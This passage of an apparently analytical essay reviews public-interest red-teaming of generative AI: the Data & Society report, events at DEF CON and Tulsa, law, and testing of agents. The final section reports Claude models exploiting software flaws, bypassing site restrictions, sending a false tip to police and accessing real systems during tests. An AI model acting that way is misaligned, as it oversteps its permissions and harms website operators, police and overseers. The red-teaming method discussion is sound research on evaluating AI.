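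Data & Society published Barrett's essay *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* in February 2026. Its subject matches the series, although the institute does not label it as a contribution. Barrett (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Washington, compares data with cash crops. Foreign lenders encouraged newly independent African countries to grow crops for export, she writes, and when prices fell late in the twentieth century, the countries' growth stalled while the lenders lost little. She fears something similar will happen if African organizations collect data mainly to make foreign AI models more diverse. Rankings of countries' "AI readiness", which institutions in rich countries produce, add to the pressure by influencing where investors put their money.

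The comparison is imperfect because a country can sell a dataset and still use a copy at home, which it cannot do with cocoa. It works better as a warning about who decides what data to collect. Barrett proposes that local data providers own and run African data collections. As a model, she cites Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on African languages and discourages "parachute research", in which outsiders arrive, gather what they need and leave little behind. She had explored similar ideas in a paper on African data ethics (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025), which she presented at FAccT.

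The series' title poses a difficulty because Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term Global South in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) warns that replacements for "Global South" may carry similar stereotypes. The brief recommends working with particular regions and power structures. Barrett does this when she writes about Masakhane, though much of her history treats Africa as a single case. She also recognizes that local communities may disagree with local developers, and argues that designers should make sure people who want no data technology can still take an equal part in society.

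## Red-teaming in the public interest

Whenever developers red-team a generative AI model, which produces new text or images in response to plain-language prompts, someone has to decide which outputs are bad. People who disagree about what the technology is for will also disagree about when it has failed. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) ask what part the public should have in deciding which outputs are bad.

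### How the team worked

Data & Society produced the report with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that helps communities recognize and manage flaws in AI systems. Tafesse is the fourth of its seven authors. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society and Borhane Blili-Hamelin of ARVA contributed equally and are the corresponding authors. Each team member wrote a memo on one question, such as who should take part in red-teaming, and the team then merged the memos. The report does not record who wrote which memo, so its arguments should be attributed to all seven authors.

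The project began in August 2023 at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference. That October, Data & Society published a policy brief, *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability*, which noted that people with very different plans for regulating AI were all promoting red-teaming. For the full report, the team surveyed the research literature, observed three public events and interviewed 26 people between August 2023 and May 2024.

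The researchers found interviewees through their own networks and through referrals from other interviewees, and they do not claim that the group is representative. Most interviewees worked in industry, universities or government. Only four were students or community participants, three from DEF CON and one from an event in Tulsa, which is very few for a report about the public. Some of the authors were also studying an event that their own organization had helped to host, since ARVA was involved in the one at DEF CON.

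### Three public events

At DEF CON, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI invited people to attack models from eight developers. Participants tried to produce 21 kinds of failure, including factual errors and bias, and organizers scored them as in a capture-the-flag security contest. One community college student asked a model about her small hometown in India, a question an engineer in California would have had little reason to try, and got an answer with nothing specific about the town. The organizers later released an open dataset of conversations that had elicited harmful content. Another student, Zuri, liked the idea of changing who has power over AI but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data."

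In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects relied more on specialists. The news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study brought together state and local election officials, journalists and experts on AI and elections. They put the same election questions to five models and rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harmfulness. A county official who knows the local registration deadline can spot a wrong date immediately, while most voters would have to look it up.

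SeedAI and Black Tech Street held Hack the Future Greenwood a month later, in Tulsa's Greenwood District. They called it "purple-teaming" because it was more collaborative than adversarial. Participants looked for a model's faults and also used it for practical tasks, such as planning a business launch. The model could not answer one participant's question about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighborhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. Another participant, who compared the day to giving "caviar to a baby," thought it overwhelmed beginners.

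*Experimental Publics*, a later paper from the same research project, distinguishes two kinds of feedback from such events. Developers can use "instrumental" feedback to improve a system, while "deliberative" feedback helps the public discuss how the technology affects them and who should control it. The paper treats Greenwood as mainly deliberative and DEF CON as a mixture. The distinction matters when judging an event, because people might leave Greenwood much better informed without producing anything a developer could use.

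### What prompting leaves out

Singh and colleagues find that most generative AI red-teaming has four steps. Organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to find or provoke bad behavior, and analyze the results so that developers can fix problems and test future models. In the third step, testers usually type prompts and adjust them based on the answers. In a 2023 online challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, for example, participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produced harmful images, such as "people eating fried chicken and watermelon," which produced racist stereotypes of Black people. The Kwanele workshops, where participants wrote their own test prompts, were a small exercise of this kind.

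Red teams in the military and in computer security do more than this. They may argue the strongest case against the prevailing view, act out an attack, or hold a "pre-mortem," in which planners assume that a plan has failed and work out why. They also probe systems for weaknesses, and this is the part of their work that prompting resembles. Security professionals often call systematic probing penetration testing, and reserve "red-teaming" for a broader look at an organization's technology, people and procedures. One of them, Will Pearce, told the researchers, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." He saw his job as telling organizations that they needed a risk assessment.

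The report's footnotes include the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterward, although the airline's rules did not allow this. A tester typing questions might have caught the mistake. A broader red team would also have asked who checks the chatbot when the rules change, and what staff should do when a customer shows them the chatbot's answer.

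*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* supports the criticism. It draws on separate interviews with 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets, and finds that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context and type of interaction. But broader testing costs more, and one AI safety practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team already limits red-teaming to major releases because of the time and expense. No team could study every organization that might use a general-purpose model.

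### Who the public is

As in the accountability papers, a public here is a group that organizes around a shared problem. Singh and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Dewey, who held that a society contains many publics, often with conflicting interests. One of the report's examples is the AIDS activists who influenced US government-sponsored research without being scientists. The report also draws on Anne Washington and Joanne Cheung, who call the public interest "the opposite of profiting from or imposing control over others." They warn against treating it as a single thing, because marginalized groups tend to lose out when someone else defines it for everyone.

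The players at DEF CON were hardly a public by Dewey's definition, since organizers had recruited them for a contest. *Experimental Publics* addresses this by naming the temporary groups that form around an organized evaluation. A practical problem remains because these groups usually break up when the event ends, leaving nobody to check whether the developer did anything in response.

Three problems kept coming up in the interviews. One was unequal power, because a few companies control models that people use all over the world. Another was uncertainty about how models should behave. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers. Google had been adding diversity terms to users' prompts. This can stop a model from drawing every chief executive as a white man, but it gives inaccurate pictures of the German army of 1943. The third problem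 was that experts disagreed, even about what red-teaming is. One cybersecurity practitioner said his colleagues get "really salty" when people apply the word to tests of fairness.

### The case for involving people earlier

The report argues that a small team inside a company cannot predict every failure of a general-purpose model, because the model's possible inputs are almost unlimited. Deciding what counts as a failure also requires a value judgment. Nearly everyone would object if a model leaked their medical records, but people may disagree about whether its summary of a political dispute is fair. Singh and colleagues conclude that a company's employees should not settle such questions alone.

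However, the public usually takes part late, because community events are easier to organize once a model is available. By then the developer has made the main design decisions. One interviewee pointed out that training a large model costs millions of dollars, so red-team findings might lead to some fine-tuning but would not justify starting again. Participants could report that a school's tutoring chatbot gives insulting examples, but they would have no say in whether the school uses one. Singh and colleagues compare this to flagging posts on social media, which also turns people's concerns into labels on data. They see it as a sign of unequal power.

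Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers could reply that no model is ever really finished, and that complaints about one version help to train the next. Some companies have gone further. *Experimental Publics* describes how Anthropic asked many people to help refine the "constitution," or set of principles, that it uses in training. So the public can sometimes influence a model's rules before training ends. It still has little say over whether a company should build the model or where others may use it, and that part of the argument is stronger.

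People need better access if they are to do more than label outputs. Testers who have only a chat window can't examine the training data or ask the staff how they handle complaints. But access often comes with a confidentiality agreement, which led some contracted red-teamers not to tell a company about a safety problem because they wanted to be free to discuss it publicly later. One interviewee suggested that governments and foundations should help pay testers so that they would not depend on the companies whose models they test.

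Singh and colleagues also want companies to be accountable for what they do with the findings. David, an auditing expert who took part in one exercise, never learned whether his feedback changed anything. Publishing every result would put pressure on companies, but it could also help attackers or tempt companies to run easy tests. The researchers suggest borrowing a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure, in which testers warn a system's owner first and publish after the owner has had time to act. This works less well for AI models, because developers often have no definitive patch to release.

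Their most original proposal is a "reasonable expectation of safety," modeled on the reasonable expectation of privacy. It depends on whether a person showed that they expected to be safe, for example by following a system's usage policy, and whether the public recognizes that expectation as reasonable. Moffatt's case fits this standard well. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

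Other cases would be harder. Companies write their own usage policies, so one could shrink the expectation by adding warnings that few people read. A woman whose face appears in a stranger's fake video may never have used the system. The authors want the public to deliberate about what is reasonable, but they do not propose a body that could turn the public's conclusions into a ruling.

### What the law requires

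When the team did its research, US policy seemed to be moving toward mandatory red-teaming. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." The order required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the federal government. It also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a consortium of more than 200 organizations that was supposed to help. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than three weeks before the team's report came out, so the report's account of US policy was already out of date.

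The European Union's AI Act, which the report also covers, remains in force. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act does not require them to include the public in this testing, so a company could comply by using only experts.

Singh and colleagues note that US law did not protect outside researchers who looked for flaws in a model in good faith but without permission, and that a company could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service.

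### AI safety and extinction risk

Singh and colleagues think fear of AI helped make red-teaming popular. They write that public debate generally framed AI as "an existential threat to humanity," and they mention the 2023 statement in which many researchers and industry leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If people think of AI as an enemy, attacking it seems the obvious way to test it. Singh and colleagues would rather describe AI and society as shaping each other, and write that "there is no society outside of AI for it to impact."

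They do not argue that extinction is impossible or estimate how likely it is. They use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm in general, and the harms they list include weapons proliferation as well as bias and misinformation. But they cite concerns that government safety agencies would put "theoretical AI risks" first, and say their own organizations want governments to address "the full range of AI harm."

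Their description explains a lot about everyday harm, since a biased model harms people through employers, schools and police forces. It does not help much with catastrophic harm, because a model that learned everything from human society could still do something that nobody in that society wanted.

### Security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared existing red-teaming exercises and found that their purpose was often vague and that they differed in what they tested, how they tested it and what decisions followed. It concluded that red-teaming can be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater," a display of safety that does little to protect anyone.

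Singh and colleagues share this worry. They quote a practitioner who compares red-teaming to a COVID-19 antigen test, because a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one proves very little. Feffer and his co-authors propose a set of questions to guide future exercises, which could lead toward a standard, but Singh and colleagues fear that standardization would make red teams predictable. They call for "permissive experimentation" instead.

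That freedom would also let a company call an afternoon of easy prompts a red-team exercise. An appendix to the report offers a partial safeguard by listing twelve design choices, such as how much access testers get and whether anyone will publish the results. Organizers don't currently have to state these choices publicly, but a weak exercise would be easier to recognize if they did.

### A larger public model

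*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a more structured public exercise. In fall 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online contest that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST and that was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers.

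Organizers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference. This team tested office software from four model owners and judged whether NIST's risk categories were useful for red-teaming. In a third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, participants looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues among those calling for public testing by outsiders, and believe that most countries developing AI could copy their approach. The open contest weakens one objection to public red-teaming, since it offered a way to find capable testers whom a company might never have hired. But all three exercises tested finished models, so they gave participants no role in design. In their short paper, Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many flaws the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. Several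 of the paper's authors belonged to Humane Intelligence, which helped run all three exercises.

Much of the other early attention to the report came from people or organizations close to it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a short notice from a funder of Data & Society, explains that red-teaming can be more effective on systems still in development. This differs slightly from the argument of Singh and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with power. Even a late test that found every flaw would leave the public without a say in the design. According to Data & Society, Blili-Hamelin and Briana Vecchione spoke for the authors at the launch discussion, and Tafesse was not on the panel.

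### When experts should do the testing

Some tests are unsuitable for a public event. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires people who can tell which instructions would work, and if the test succeeds, organizers should not publish the result. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that national security concerns have driven earlier red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Singh and colleagues describe one such exercise from 2023, in which the RAND Corporation had people play attackers planning a biological attack. RAND compared plans made with a language model to plans made without one.

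This was much closer to a military simulation than to a prompting contest. Singh and colleagues find that specialists in deliberate attacks tend to use broader methods than people who study harm to ordinary users. Feffer and his co-authors usefully divide the work into risks whose definition and danger people agree on and risks they dispute. The public has much more to contribute on disputed questions, such as whether a joke is offensive or a history lesson leaves someone out, than on agreed dangers, such as a model giving working instructions for nerve gas.

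### Testing AI agents

Public prompting events may also miss the failures of AI agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites. They had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). One had sent a police department a tip claiming it might have information about a homicide. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

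A contest like the one at DEF CON would probably have missed most of these failures. Its participants judged what a model wrote, but these failures were actions, which an agent may take many steps into a task that looks routine. Organizers could let people test agents on a copy of the web, though someone would have to read long records of what each agent did. Testing on live websites could cause harm. Singh and colleagues mention a television station in St. Louis that tested security at local schools and set off a lockdown and panic.

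Members of the public could still help judge what the agents did. A police clerk knows how much time a false tip wastes, and the person who runs a county website knows why it limits access to certain records. They might also suggest situations a developer would not think to test.

The report's case for looking beyond prompts is stronger for an incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which some of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. A question about the setup might have uncovered that misunderstanding, which a clever prompt was unlikely to do. Ryan, a security practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed in 2023, listed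 several questions he thought a red team should ask about a model, including "What is it going to be connected to?"
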